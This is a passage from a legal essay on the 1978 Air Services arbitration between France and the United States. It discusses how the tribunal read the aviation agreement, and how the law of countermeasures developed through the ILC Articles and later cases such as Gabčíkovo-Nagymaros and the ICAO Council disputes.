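The United States chose Thomas Ehrlich for the tribunal, France chose Paul Reuter, and Willem Riphagen, a Dutch scholar, presided. The tribunal first considered France's objection that Pan Am should have exhausted its remedies in French courts, where it had sued in May, and unanimously rejected it. The agreement gave the right to operate air services to the two governments themselves, and the tribunal thought that nothing could substitute for letting the aircraft fly.

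The agreement's only provision on changing aircraft was Section VI of its annex. It allowed changes in France and the United States if they were economical, kept the long-range character of the service and respected the other terms of the agreement. It did not mention third countries. France argued that what the agreement did not permit was forbidden, because each state is sovereign over its airspace and a treaty that limits this sovereignty should be read strictly. (The ICJ later declined to presume that treaty limits on sovereignty should be read restrictively.) France also relied on the maxim that mentioning one thing excludes others, so permission for changes in two countries implied a ban everywhere else. The United States argued that Section VI restricted changes only in those two countries and left airlines free to change aircraft elsewhere.

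Riphagen and Ehrlich thought that Section VI alone could not support either of these "extreme positions", and turned to the rest of the agreement. The agreement left most operating decisions to the parties and their airlines. It did not regulate crew numbers or types of aircraft, and nobody had needed to amend it when jets replaced propeller aircraft. Apart from those on fares and capacity, its rules on how airlines operated dealt mainly with what they did in the parties' own territory. The majority found this natural, since a government cares more about what happens in its own country than in someone else's.

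An airline must sometimes be able to change aircraft in a third country. For instance, an aircraft may break down and the only replacement may be smaller. An airline that flies around the world has to change somewhere, and the majority saw no reason why it should have to use the same size of aircraft for every stage. But an unlimited right to change would let airlines evade the agreement's rules on capacity, which tied the number of seats mainly to demand between the airline's home country and the final destination. An airline allowed to pick up passengers at an intermediate stop could arrive there in a small aircraft and leave in a large one, just to carry more local traffic than those rules allowed.

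The majority distinguished legitimate changes of aircraft from evasion by asking whether the service was continuous. Because the agreement referred to services along a route from one end to the other, they inferred that an airline may change aircraft on the way if the flights still form a single service. It may not use the change to run what are really separate services, or as an excuse for a long delay. Pan Am's plan fitted this test well. Since the airline could not board Paris passengers in London, it would almost certainly have fewer people on the last leg, and a smaller aircraft was the obvious choice.

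The majority admitted that the agreement never stated this test. They checked it against three other kinds of evidence, none of which added much:

- A similar Anglo-American agreement, made in Bermuda a few months earlier, was a compromise between a British wish to require permission for all changes and an American wish to require it for none. They found it consistent with their test, though it did not bind France.
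- American airlines had changed aircraft in third countries under the 1946 agreement before. The majority concluded only that this practice did not point to a different answer.
- The United States cited thousands of changes under its agreements with other countries. The arbitrators had no time to examine those agreements and drew no firm conclusion from them.

#### Reuter's dissent

Reuter thought his colleagues had misunderstood why the agreement did not cover third countries. In his opinion, its drafters knew they disagreed about the subject and signed anyway, rather than overlooking it or considering it too minor to mention. He thought a tribunal could fill a gap by drawing general principles from a treaty only if specific evidence showed that the parties wanted that. If they had deliberately left a disagreement open, only they could resolve it, because a tribunal that did so for them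 would be legislating.

Other rules of international law still answered the question. Reuter found them in the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. It gives every state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, and airlines need a state's permission to run scheduled services there. Pan Am therefore needed French consent.

He thought the two governments' promise of close collaboration imposed a demanding duty to negotiate, so France could not withhold consent as it pleased. In his view, France could refuse only if a change of aircraft upset the balance of concessions in the agreement or seriously endangered a legitimate French interest. In many cases neither condition would be met, and the airline would then have a right to permission. France had approved changes to a single smaller aircraft in Rome and Barcelona, but had objected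 when an airline wanted to spread one flight's passengers over several aircraft in Shannon. In the London case, he thought France was entitled to compensation and perhaps to safeguards, and that the smaller size of the second aircraft was only one point to negotiate.

Reuter and the majority might therefore have reached similar results on an ordinary swap of a large aircraft for a small one, but they differed over who had to act first. The majority's test let Pan Am start flying and left France to object if the service was not truly continuous. Under Reuter's approach, Pan Am could not start until the governments had negotiated, and the United States might have had to give something in return for permission.

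#### The rule behind the gap

The majority and Reuter both relied on the Chicago Convention. The majority described it as the foundation of a "remarkably open" system and concluded that activities in third countries "are generally permitted absent a specific prohibition". Reuter drew on its principle of sovereignty over airspace, under which a foreign airline needs permission. Once they had chosen different background rules, they reached opposite results almost automatically from the missing provision. The judges in *Lotus* had faced the same choice in 1927 between looking for a prohibition and a permission.

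Which rule seems natural depends partly on where one thinks the conduct took place. Pan Am could accurately be described either as changing aircraft in London, which hardly concerned France, or as landing a certain kind of flight in Paris and so using French airspace, where sovereignty is strongest. The *Lotus* judges faced a similar difficulty when they asked whether the lieutenant's negligence had taken place on the French ship or the Turkish one.

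The majority's view seems slightly better on the evidence. Reuter demanded specific proof before anyone filled a gap, but his account of a deliberate disagreement rested mostly on the structure of Section VI and the governments' known interests. The two governments had found no record of negotiations on the point, and the documents before the tribunal contained no sign that they had discussed it in more than thirty years of applying the agreement. In Reuter's favour, the Bermuda talks show that American and British negotiators were arguing about this subject early in 1946, so the drafters of the French agreement probably knew of the problem. The majority had also largely devised their test themselves, however sensible it was.

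The tribunal decided by two votes to one that an American airline could make the change in London, provided that the service was continuous and did not consist of separate services. This answer was binding.

### Paragraph 81 clause by clause

The retaliation raised a newer problem. Damrosch recalls in *The Legitimacy of Economic Sanctions as Countermeasures for Wrongful Acts* (2019) that when she was assigned to research it, there were few if any precedents and she found no ready answers in case law or scholarship.

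The United States first asked the tribunal not to decide whether its measures against France were lawful. It said the flight ban had never taken effect, so France had suffered no injury and there was no live dispute. France replied that it wanted a declaration that the measures were unlawful, and that the United States could still use Part 213 against it. The arbitrators unanimously agreed to answer the question because both governments had submitted it and the ban would have caused injury if it had taken effect.

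The arbitrators then discussed "counter-measures", putting the word in quotation marks when they introduced it. The IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case*, a teaching extract from an institute at New York University, explains in its notes that the term was replacing "reprisal", probably because people associated reprisals with armed force. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but becomes lawful as a response to an earlier illegal act. The ban on Air France's flights fits this description because France had a right to those flights under the 1960 exchange. The United States would not have needed this justification if it had merely withdrawn a voluntary favour.

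Writers often quote only the words "each State establishes for itself its legal situation" from paragraph 81 of the award, but several qualifications surround them.

The opening words limit the statement to "the rules of present-day international law". The arbitrators were describing the law of 1978, when few disputes had a tribunal available to hear them. They did not present states' judging their own obligations as permanent or desirable.

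The arbitrators made an exception for "special obligations arising under particular treaties", especially those that set up mechanisms within international organisations. States can therefore agree to give up judging for themselves. The arbitrators evidently did not think France and the United States had done so in 1946, although their agreement provided for consultation and advisory arbitration. A promise to consult and to seek an opinion was too weak to replace each state's own judgment.

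The main clause is weaker in French than in English. The tribunal signed the award in both languages and made the two texts equally authoritative. In the French text, each state "apprécie pour lui-même" its legal situation, meaning that it assesses the situation for itself. The English verb, "establishes", can suggest that a state's opinion creates its legal position, whereas "apprécie" suggests only that the state forms a view of a position that already exists. The French is easier to reconcile with the rest of the award, because the arbitrators had just used some thirty paragraphs to correct one government's assessment of its own rights.

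Under the next sentence, if a situation "in one State's view" amounts to a breach by another, the first state may "affirm its rights" through countermeasures, within the general rules on armed force. The United States could threaten to suspend French flights, but a state could not use the paragraph to justify answering a treaty breach with troops.

The paragraph applies to both sides. If the United States could assess its own legal position, so could France, and France was free to treat the American orders as a new breach and respond to them. When each state may respond based on its own view, the exchange has no natural end.

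The arbitrators also did not decide whether a state may respond by breaking a rule unrelated to the original dispute, because both the refusal to Pan Am and the ban on Air France concerned flights under the same arrangement. They did not discuss the law of treaties, which allows a state to suspend or end a treaty only after a material (serious) breach, although both governments had argued about this. France said that it had committed no breach, and certainly no material one, while the United States pointed to the disruption and losses that Pan Am had suffered. The IILJ notes conclude that the general law on countermeasures supplements treaty law and permits a response even to a minor breach.

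### How much retaliation was too much

France objected that the American measures were disproportionate. According to the United Nations text, it argued that the ban would have cost Air France far more than the refusal cost Pan Am, and would have taken away an undisputed right in answer to the loss of one that France disputed. The United States answered that the two services were roughly equivalent, and that a state could respond to the loss of a contested right by suspending an uncontested one.

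The arbitrators agreed that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence" with the alleged breach. They thought that one could judge this only approximately, by weighing the questions of principle as well as the airlines' losses. France had rejected all changes of aircraft in third countries, and this position might affect the agreements with many countries on which the United States had built its air transport policy. Given that policy, the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". Neither government had supplied enough evidence for a firmer view.

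It is reasonable to consider the principle at stake as well as the money lost. If France had imposed a tiny loss on Pan Am to establish a rule that would hurt American airlines everywhere, a response of equal cost would have been too small for what was at stake. But a government can describe almost any dispute as a matter of principle, and outsiders cannot check the limits of that claim as they can with a financial loss. The approach also favours large states, because a country with dozens of aviation agreements can say that one unfavourable interpretation threatens all of them, while a country with only two cannot claim that much is at risk.

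Reuter joined the unanimous vote on the retaliation but qualified his support. He accepted that principles count but wanted to assess them by their probable effects. He also thought the real dispute was wider than the two questions the governments had put to the tribunal, and that one should judge proportionality against it. He wrote that one could still have "serious doubts on the proportionality" of the American measures, which the tribunal had been unable to assess definitely.

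The uncertainty came partly from the United States. The arbitrators could not tell whether the Board had wanted simple reciprocity, a faster settlement or a warning to other countries. They doubted that the officials responsible had studied the question very closely, and they found it understandable that France had read the orders differently from how the United States may have meant them. One government may see a measure as a limited reply while the other sees it as punishment, and it is hard to judge whether a measure is proportionate without knowing its purpose.

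### When negotiations or a tribunal limit retaliation

France objected more broadly that retaliation had been unnecessary. It argued that a state may take reprisals only if it has no other legal way to obtain satisfaction and the other side has refused a formal demand. Because the agreement offered arbitration, France said, the United States should have used that first. Damrosch reports that the French lawyers relied on the 1928 *Naulilaa* award between Portugal and Germany, the classic authority on reprisals.

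The United States replied that this restriction, if it existed, applied only to armed reprisals. It argued that the restriction could not extend to other measures until standing tribunals could order immediate interim protection, because otherwise a state accused of a breach could keep the benefit of its conduct while it delayed the arbitration.

The arbitrators largely agreed with the United States. They wrote that a countermeasure is meant to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating. Before the dispute, each country's airlines could use the routes that the two governments had exchanged in 1960. France then stopped Pan Am while Air France went on flying to Los Angeles. The United States restored the balance "in a negative way" by threatening to stop the Air France service as well.

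The arbitrators also warned that a countermeasure may provoke another and make the conflict worse. In their view, a state that takes one should be betting that the other side is wise, not that it is weak. It should also act with great moderation and make a real effort to resolve the dispute. They added that disturbances in air traffic can have wide and unforeseeable effects. But they did not think that the law of the time prohibited countermeasures during negotiations, particularly when the state that took them had also offered a quicker way to a settlement.

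Their answer changed as a dispute moved closer to a tribunal that could act. The table sets out the stages they distinguished.

| Stage of the dispute | May a state begin countermeasures? | Position in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| The governments are negotiating | Yes, with moderation and a genuine effort to settle | Board's order of 9 May to file schedules |
| They have accepted arbitration, but no tribunal can act yet | Yes, if the state does all it can to speed up the arbitration | Board's order of 31 May to stop flights |
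| A tribunal can act and can order interim measures | No, so far as the tribunal can achieve the same purpose | The agreement of 11 July cancelled the orders |
| An institution ensures some enforcement of obligations | No | The 1946 agreement had no such institution |

The change at the third stage follows from the purpose of countermeasures. If a tribunal can order an airline's flights to continue until it rules, the injured state no longer needs countermeasures to protect itself. The tribunal may also end measures that a state has already begun. But the arbitrators accepted that a right to retaliate might partly survive where a tribunal has only narrow powers to give interim orders. The rule resembles a 1934 resolution, quoted by Damrosch, in which the Institute of International Law, a society of scholars, rejected reprisals where a court had compulsory jurisdiction and could order timely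 interim measures.

Under Article X of the agreement, either government in the Pan Am dispute could start an arbitration alone. Each then had two months to name an arbitrator, and the two governments had one further month to agree on a third. After that, the President of the ICJ would make any missing appointments, so France could have delayed the process but not blocked it. The tribunal's opinion would have been only advisory.

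The arbitrators considered that some months without a tribunal were enough to permit countermeasures, as long as the state taking them did "everything in its power to expedite the arbitration". They found that the United States had done so. The record supports this finding, because the United States had offered binding arbitration five days before the Board's first order. A government that retaliated and then avoided a ruling could not rely on this part of the award.

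### What if France had been right?

The tribunal accepted, by two votes to one, that American airlines could change aircraft in London. All three members then concluded that the United States had the right to take the measures it took. Some readers take this to mean that a state may retaliate whenever it honestly believes, even mistakenly, that another has broken the law. Whether the award supports that view depends on paragraph 74, which people quote much less often than paragraph 81.

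In paragraph 74 the arbitrators wrote that they had to consider the American action "regardless of the answer" to the question whether France had violated the agreement. They then defined their task more exactly, as determining whether the United States had violated its obligations "even if it were assumed" both that France had broken the agreement first and that a later finding to this effect bound France. This definition qualifies the first statement, which taken alone suggests that an actual breach was irrelevant.

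That assumption favours the United States. By assuming a French breach, the arbitrators could consider France's other complaints separately. Retaliation can be unlawful even in response to a real breach, for instance because it is excessive or because the injured state should have gone to arbitration first. The tribunal rejected those complaints. It therefore decided that a state responding to a real breach need not wait for a binding determination that the breach occurred, but it did not have to decide what happens when there was no breach.

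Other wording in the award is easier to reconcile with the wider reading. Damrosch points out that the arbitrators repeatedly referred to an "alleged" breach and, in paragraph 81, to a violation "in one State's view". She compares this with the ICJ's 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran, where the judges described American sanctions as a response to what the United States "believed to be" grave violations by Iran. But the ICJ also found that Iran had committed violations, so the belief was correct.

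Both governments treated an actual breach as necessary, and neither asked the arbitrators to excuse a mistaken belief that one had occurred. France argued that the reprisals were unjustified partly because it had not breached the agreement. The United States accepted that it needed a prior breach, but said that France had committed one at Orly, whether or not a tribunal had confirmed it yet. Paragraph 84 is consistent with this shared view, since it describes countermeasures as contrary to international law but justified by another state's violation, although it again refers to an alleged violation. It would be surprising if the tribunal had adopted a much more permissive rule that nobody had argued for without explaining it.

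Reuter's vote is the best evidence on the other side. He believed that Pan Am needed French consent, yet he agreed that the United States had the right to retaliate. If only an actual breach can justify a countermeasure, these positions look inconsistent. He may have thought that the American belief in a breach was enough, or he may have been applying the assumption in paragraph 74 and answering a hypothetical question. He might also have thought that France had failed in its duty to negotiate, a duty he took very seriously. He wrote that he accepted the tribunal's legal analysis, but he did not address this point, so his vote cannot settle the question.

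The tribunal did not find that France had broken the agreement. Question A was whether, in general, an American airline had the right to change aircraft in London, and the arbitrators stressed that they had not been asked whether any particular act was a breach. They attached a condition about continuous service to their answer but did not examine whether the flights of early May had met it. If those flights met the condition, as they probably did, then France broke the agreement.

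Damrosch's article describes possible ways to treat a government that turns out to be wrong. A draft convention published by Harvard scholars in 1935 would have let a state suspend its treaty obligations provisionally while it sought a ruling, but only the ruling could finally justify the suspension. She also outlines a variant in which a court would hold that retaliation without a prior breach was unjustified, then consider the state's good faith when deciding whether it owed compensation. The arbitrators did not need to choose either approach, and they did not do so.

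The problem was practical even then. Damrosch mentions an aviation dispute of 1974 and 1975 in which the United States adopted a new interpretation of a standard treaty clause as a basis for retaliating against the Netherlands. Although she was a lawyer who had defended American retaliation against France, she thought a tribunal might well have ruled against the new interpretation.

The same problem could easily have arisen in the Pan Am case. If one other arbitrator had agreed with Reuter, France would have been entitled to insist on its consent. If the ban on Air France's flights had also taken effect in July, the United States would have grounded a lawful service in response to a breach that had not happened. The award does not address whether the United States would have owed France compensation, though the International Law Commission later rejected the idea that paragraph 81 protects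 a state whose belief proves wrong.

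## The risk a state takes when it acts on its own view of a breach

According to the ILC Articles and their commentary, which the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may act on its own assessment that another state has broken the law. If the assessment is wrong, the response is itself a breach, and the state that made the mistake owes reparation. The Air Services arbitrators did not have to decide what happens when a state retaliates against a breach that never occurred.

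### Acting at its own peril

Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only against a state that "is responsible for an internationally wrongful act". The commentary, reprinted in the compilation *Countermeasures*, treats this as an objective standard. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the breach proves unfounded.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that only another state's earlier breach can justify. Suppose one state bars another's airline because it believes the other has exceeded a fishing quota. If the other state has not exceeded it, nothing justifies the ban, and the first state has broken the air agreement.

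In a footnote, the Commission said that paragraph 81 of the Air Services award, on each state's own view of a breach, did not mean that the United States would have been justified "whether or not France was in breach". It added that the tribunal had held that the United States was responding to an actual French breach, and had not decided that an unjustified belief would have been enough.

The footnote is right that the tribunal did not decide the point about belief. But the tribunal only assumed a French breach when it examined the American orders, and the United Nations text contains no finding of one after paragraph 81. The Commission seems to have inferred a breach from the tribunal's answer on changing aircraft in London and treated the inference as a holding.

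The commentary is imprecise about the case in other places too. It states that the American measure suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles, although the order never took effect. It also cites the award for the rule that a state must demand compliance before it retaliates, but the cited paragraphs discuss the duty to negotiate and do not mention such a demand.

These slips barely weaken the rule about mistakes, which has better support elsewhere. At the 1930 Hague conference on codifying international law, every government that replied on the point considered reprisals to require a prior wrongful act. Crawford (1994), in *Counter-measures as Interim Measures*, wrote that a state cannot justify unlawful conduct merely by asserting that it believes the other side broke the law first. He later completed the Articles as the Commission's special rapporteur, the member in charge of the drafting.

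Crawford noted that two earlier rapporteurs had also required an actual breach in their drafts. One was Willem Riphagen, who had presided over the Air Services tribunal. It seems unlikely that Riphagen would have included this requirement if he thought his tribunal had dispensed with it.

### What makes a countermeasure lawful

Even a state that is right about the breach must meet further conditions. Its countermeasures must aim to make the other state stop the breach and repair the damage, not to punish it. Once the other state has done both, Article 53 requires the countermeasures to end. The injured state may take them only against the responsible state. In the *Cysne* case, which the IILJ notes describe, Germany answered a British breach by adding goods to its list of contraband, then sank a Portuguese ship that was carrying them. The arbitrators ruled against Germany because Portugal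 had done nothing to provoke it. A countermeasure may still have side effects on third countries, such as lost trade, if it does not infringe their rights.

Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible. Crawford compares freezing a state's assets with confiscating them. The state keeps title to frozen assets and can use them again when the freeze ends, whereas confiscation may transfer ownership at once.

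Before it acts, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, give notice that it has decided to act, and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. The commentary gives the example of a freeze on bank accounts, which the other state could empty as soon as it heard that the freeze was coming.

Countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, violations of fundamental human rights or peremptory norms, or reprisals that humanitarian law forbids. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal rejected Suriname's claim that its threat of force in a dispute with Guyana was a lawful countermeasure. Diplomats and embassies are also protected. According to the commentary, diplomats would otherwise become "resident hostages" for their governments' alleged wrongs.

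The table compares these conditions with the 1978 award.

| Condition | Air Services award, 1978 | ILC Articles, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier breach | Assumed for the purpose of the analysis | Required, whatever the acting state believed |
| Purpose | To restore equality and encourage negotiation | Only to bring about an end to the breach and reparation |
| Size | Some equivalence; not "clearly disproportionate" | "Commensurate with the injury", given the gravity of the breach and the rights in question |
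| Reversibility | Not discussed | Required as far as possible |
| Prior steps | A genuine effort to settle the dispute | A demand, notice and an offer to negotiate, with an exception for urgent measures |
| Forbidden means | Armed force, under the general rules | Force, and breaches of the other protected obligations |
| Case before a tribunal | No new measures, so far as the tribunal can achieve the same purpose | No measures if the breach has stopped and the tribunal can bind both states |

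The Articles are stricter than the award on most points. On proportionality, the Commission chose a positive test because it feared that a negative test such as "not clearly disproportionate" would leave too much room for abuse.

The Articles are more permissive than the award in one respect, though. Under the award, a state generally loses the right to begin countermeasures once a tribunal is able to protect its interests, whereas under Article 52 it loses that right only if the other state has also stopped the disputed conduct. An accused state that continues the conduct while the tribunal considers the case can therefore still face countermeasures. Crawford had criticised an earlier draft for this, pointing out that a state may honestly believe its conduct is lawful and that making it stop can amount to "capitulation" before anyone has ruled. He would have asked the accused state only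 to suspend the conduct where it could and to limit the harm in the meantime.

The American measures of 1978 would probably have met the procedural conditions, since the United States had asked France to reconsider, offered arbitration and given six weeks' notice of the flight ban. The ban would also have been fairly easy to reverse. Under the Articles, most of the argument would have been about whether the measures were proportionate and whether France had broken the agreement, as the arbitrators assumed.

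### Other ways to respond

A government that suspects a breach has alternatives to countermeasures, and the consequences of a mistake vary among them. The safest is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid. Retorsion doesn't need an earlier breach to justify it, so an error about the facts creates no legal liability. But the state must have something to withhold that it does not owe. An embargo, for example, is retorsion if no treaty guarantees the trade, but otherwise it needs a legal justification.

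Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows a state to suspend or terminate a treaty because of the other side's material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Suspension under Article 60 changes the obligations themselves, whereas a state that takes countermeasures remains bound by the obligation it is temporarily not performing, so it must be ready to resume. In a treaty with many parties, a specially affected state may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, and disarmament treaties are the usual example.

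These rights also depend on the breach being real and serious. The Vienna Convention adds a procedure that normally includes written notice and three months for objections.

By contrast, a state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles (International Law Commission, 2007), breaking an obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to cause the situation, or if the obligation rules out the plea. Even a successful plea leaves open whether the state must pay for the losses it caused.

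Self-defence is the only one of these grounds that permits armed force. It requires an armed attack, and an ordinary treaty breach is not one. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the ICJ held that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is also objective and leaves no room for a state's own discretion.

### Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros

A dispute over the Danube involved three of these grounds. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work, citing the danger to the environment. Czechoslovakia built a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory and diverted the river into it in October 1992. After Czechoslovakia split up, Slovakia and Hungary took the dispute to the ICJ.

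Hungary pleaded necessity in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). The judges accepted that necessity can excuse a breach in exceptional cases, but held that the state concerned is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. They agreed that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, and that a danger far in the future could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Although Hungary's concern was sincere, they rejected its plea because the dangers it described were still uncertain in 1989 and it had other ways of dealing with them.

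Czechoslovakia had therefore been right that Hungary was in breach, but it still lost on the diversion, which sent most of the river's water through the new canal. The Court held that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by taking control of a shared river on its own authority and depriving Hungary of a fair share of the water. In *Air Services*, the importance of the principle at stake had helped to justify the retaliation, but here the nature of the rights affected favoured Hungary, the state that had committed the first breach. Because the diversion was disproportionate, the Court did not have to decide whether it was reversible.

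Slovakia had argued mainly that Variant C was lawful in itself, and only in the alternative that it could be a countermeasure. In his dissent in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, Vereshchetin (1997) replied that the parties' arguments did not bind the Court. He quoted an earlier version of the Commission's commentary, under which it is "an objective question" whether something is a countermeasure. A state's own view of its conduct therefore neither makes it a countermeasure nor prevents it from being one.

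Hungary had also announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty, partly because it regarded Variant C as a material breach. The ICJ found this premature because building the works was not yet a breach. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water five months later. Hungary had correctly predicted the diversion, but it could not terminate the treaty for a breach that had not yet happened. The Court concluded that both states had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force.

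### Whether a reasonable mistake should excuse a state

The rule that a state acts at its own peril can seem harsh on a government that has investigated carefully. Such a government often has to decide before any tribunal can rule, and sometimes the other state holds the evidence. The Air Services arbitrators themselves disagreed about what the 1946 agreement meant, so a government could have misread it without being careless. One could therefore treat a reasonable mistake as a complete excuse and conclude that the mistaken state did nothing unlawful.

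This would be unfair to the other state, which would lose something it was owed although it had done nothing wrong. The other state would also be unable to take countermeasures in reply, since these require a wrongful act. If both governments had reasonable but incompatible beliefs, both could stop performing their obligations without breaking the law. The agreement would then bind neither state while they disagreed, and each would have the kind of self-judged duty that Lauterpacht refused to call legal.

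The alternative is to treat the mistaken response as unlawful but take the reasonableness of the mistake into account when deciding the remedy. The ILC Articles leave limited room for this. Article 31 requires full reparation, and good faith does not reduce it. But Article 39 allows a tribunal to consider how far the injured state contributed to its own injury, deliberately or through negligence. A state that hid documents that would have cleared it, or refused an inspection it had promised, could therefore receive less compensation. If the mistake caused no financial loss, an apology might be enough.

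The two approaches may differ less over compensation than they appear to, because Article 27 leaves that question open even when a state has a valid excuse. They differ more over whether the innocent state may respond with countermeasures of its own. It should probably keep that right, since it may have no court to turn to either. But an honest error can then start a cycle of lawful retaliation. A government that is unsure of its evidence can reduce this danger by choosing measures it can quickly reverse.

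The Commission's commentary does not recognise reasonable error as a separate defence for a state that takes countermeasures. According to the commentary, the same is true of the other circumstances that can justify a breach, such as self-defence and necessity.

### When a tribunal cannot examine the first breach

A state can lose this defence even if it was right about the breach. In 2002 Mexico began taxing soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt American-owned producers of corn syrup. Mexico said the tax was a response to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and to the United States' persistent refusal to help settle the dispute. Corn Products International, an American company, sued Mexico under the part of NAFTA that let investors bring claims against governments.

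The tribunal in *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008) found that the tax violated NAFTA and rejected Mexico's countermeasures defence for two reasons. First, investors had rights of their own under the agreement, which Mexico could not take away to put pressure on the United States. Second, the tribunal regarded an earlier American breach as "an absolute precondition" for a lawful countermeasure. Because the United States was not a party to the case, the tribunal had no jurisdiction to decide whether such a breach had occurred, so Mexico could not prove an essential part of its defence.

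The tribunal did not assume an American breach, although the arbitrators in 1978 had assumed a French one. An assumption in Mexico's favour would have let an untested accusation against an absent state defeat the company's claim. The result was still hard on Mexico, which complained that the United States was obstructing the procedure that could have settled the matter.

Mexico might well have lost even with proof of a breach. In 2007 another tribunal heard a claim by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle over the same tax. It found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce American compliance. It also found the tax disproportionate, because Mexico could have pursued that aim without impairing the protection of investors.

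In the ICAO Council cases, four governments cited a similar difficulty to try to avoid a hearing. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in June 2017. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The Council can decide disputes under the Chicago Convention. The four governments described the closures as countermeasures against earlier Qatari breaches, including breaches of regional security commitments called the Riyadh Agreements. They argued that the Council had no jurisdiction over the complaint because an aviation body could not judge such matters.

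The ICAO Council rejected the objection, and in July 2020 the ICJ dismissed the governments' appeals. It held that the Council still had jurisdiction even if a government might raise countermeasures as a defence. Otherwise a state could escape any agreed procedure by calling its conduct a countermeasure. Article 50 of the ILC Articles provides a related safeguard by requiring a state that takes countermeasures to keep following any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and the other state. The ICJ had reasoned similarly in a 1972 case between India and Pakistan, observing that one purpose of such procedures may be to test whether a suspension is valid.

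The ICAO Council was better placed than the *Corn Products* tribunal because Qatar, the state accused of the earlier breaches, was a party to the proceedings and could answer the accusation. However, the ICJ ruled only on jurisdiction and did not decide whether Qatar had broken any obligation or whether the closures were lawful.

### The argument over who benefits

Judge Cançado Trindade voted to dismiss the appeals but wrote separately because he rejected countermeasures altogether. He argued in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2020) that they "rely upon force rather than conscience" and had no proper place in the law of state responsibility. He regretted that the ICJ had mentioned them in 1997 and again in 2020.

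Much of his opinion consists of objections raised in the Commission's debates. Shi Jiuyong of China said in 1992 that many small states equated countermeasures with aggression or intervention. Peter Kabatsi of Uganda thought that legalising them would help the strong and rich against the weak and poor. Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao of India objected to encouraging any state to take the law into its own hands, no matter how real the provocation. Governments raised similar concerns, and at least one, Greece, wanted countermeasures prohibited entirely.

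Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, the special rapporteur before Crawford, shared the fear of abuse but proposed to control countermeasures rather than ban them. Under his draft Article 12, an injured state had to exhaust the available dispute settlement procedures and warn the other state before taking countermeasures. It could still take interim measures of protection until an international body had ruled on them, and it could go further if the other state would not cooperate in good faith. In 1995 he also called for an organised reaction within the United Nations.

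His proposal was not easy to apply. Crawford noted that it did not define "interim measures". According to a United Nations record of the Commission's debates, one member complained that the duty to exhaust all procedures was unclear, but still considered dispute settlement an "indispensable complement" to any rules on unilateral reactions.

In 1993 the Commission's drafting committee produced a weaker version. An injured state would have to use or offer a settlement procedure, but it could take countermeasures at the same time. Crawford saw that this would help with asset freezes, which fail if the owner hears about them early. But he worried that the draft would also let states take much more drastic action without warning, and might turn disputes into "trials of competing strength".

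If countermeasures were banned, whichever state broke the law first could keep the benefits while its victim had to go on performing its obligations. This is the main argument against a ban, and it resembles the American argument about delay in *Air Services*. Dawidowicz (2015), in *Third-party countermeasures*, reports that some members also worried that states without peaceful means of pressure might be more likely to turn to force. He was writing about countermeasures by states that had not been directly injured, which Article 54 neither approves nor forbids, but the concern applies to injured states as well.

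Dawidowicz also found that some of the critics had used countermeasures themselves. Tanzania told the General Assembly's legal committee that countermeasures threatened small and weak states, but it had taken them against South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi and Zimbabwe. This shows that great powers are not the only states able to use countermeasures, but it does not answer the complaint about inequality, since none of those targets was a great power. A small country that suspended trade with a large one would probably hurt itself more than the large one.

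The argument against a ban is convincing, but it has less force against Arangio-Ruiz's draft, which already allowed a victim to protect itself while a case was pending and to retaliate against a state that refused to cooperate. His scheme would also have helped weaker states, because a powerful accuser would have had to bring its case to a third party where one was available. The obstacle was that governments would have had to accept third-party settlement much more widely than they do. Cançado Trindade confronted this obstacle more directly by denying that an international court's jurisdiction should depend on consent. If it did not, states would have much less need for countermeasures, but the ICJ reaffirmed in the 2020 judgments that its jurisdiction does.

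The Commission's final Articles of 2001 require a state that takes countermeasures to offer negotiations, but not arbitration or any other form of third-party settlement. A state targeted by countermeasures can take its accuser before a judge only if both have agreed to that outside the Articles. The Commission suggested that a later diplomatic conference, if states decided to hold one, could consider whether to add a procedure for settling disputes.

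## How treaties change who decides

The Air Services arbitrators wrote in paragraph 81 that each state assesses its own legal position unless special treaty obligations provide otherwise. Some treaties give a state's own opinion more weight than it has under general law, while others leave the decision to a panel or an international council. A treaty usually specifies who decides only some of the questions that can arise, and states continue to argue about the rest.

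### Clauses that leave the judgement to a state

Under a self-judging clause, a state's own view of whether a condition is met is wholly or partly decisive. Suppose a trade treaty lets a party close its border. If the treaty allows this when closure is "necessary" for the party's security, a court can examine whether it was necessary. If the treaty allows it when the party "considers" closure necessary, a court can ask little more than whether the government honestly thought so. If the treaty allows it whenever the party "decides" that its security is in danger, a court can examine hardly anything except whether the party made that decision and followed the required steps.

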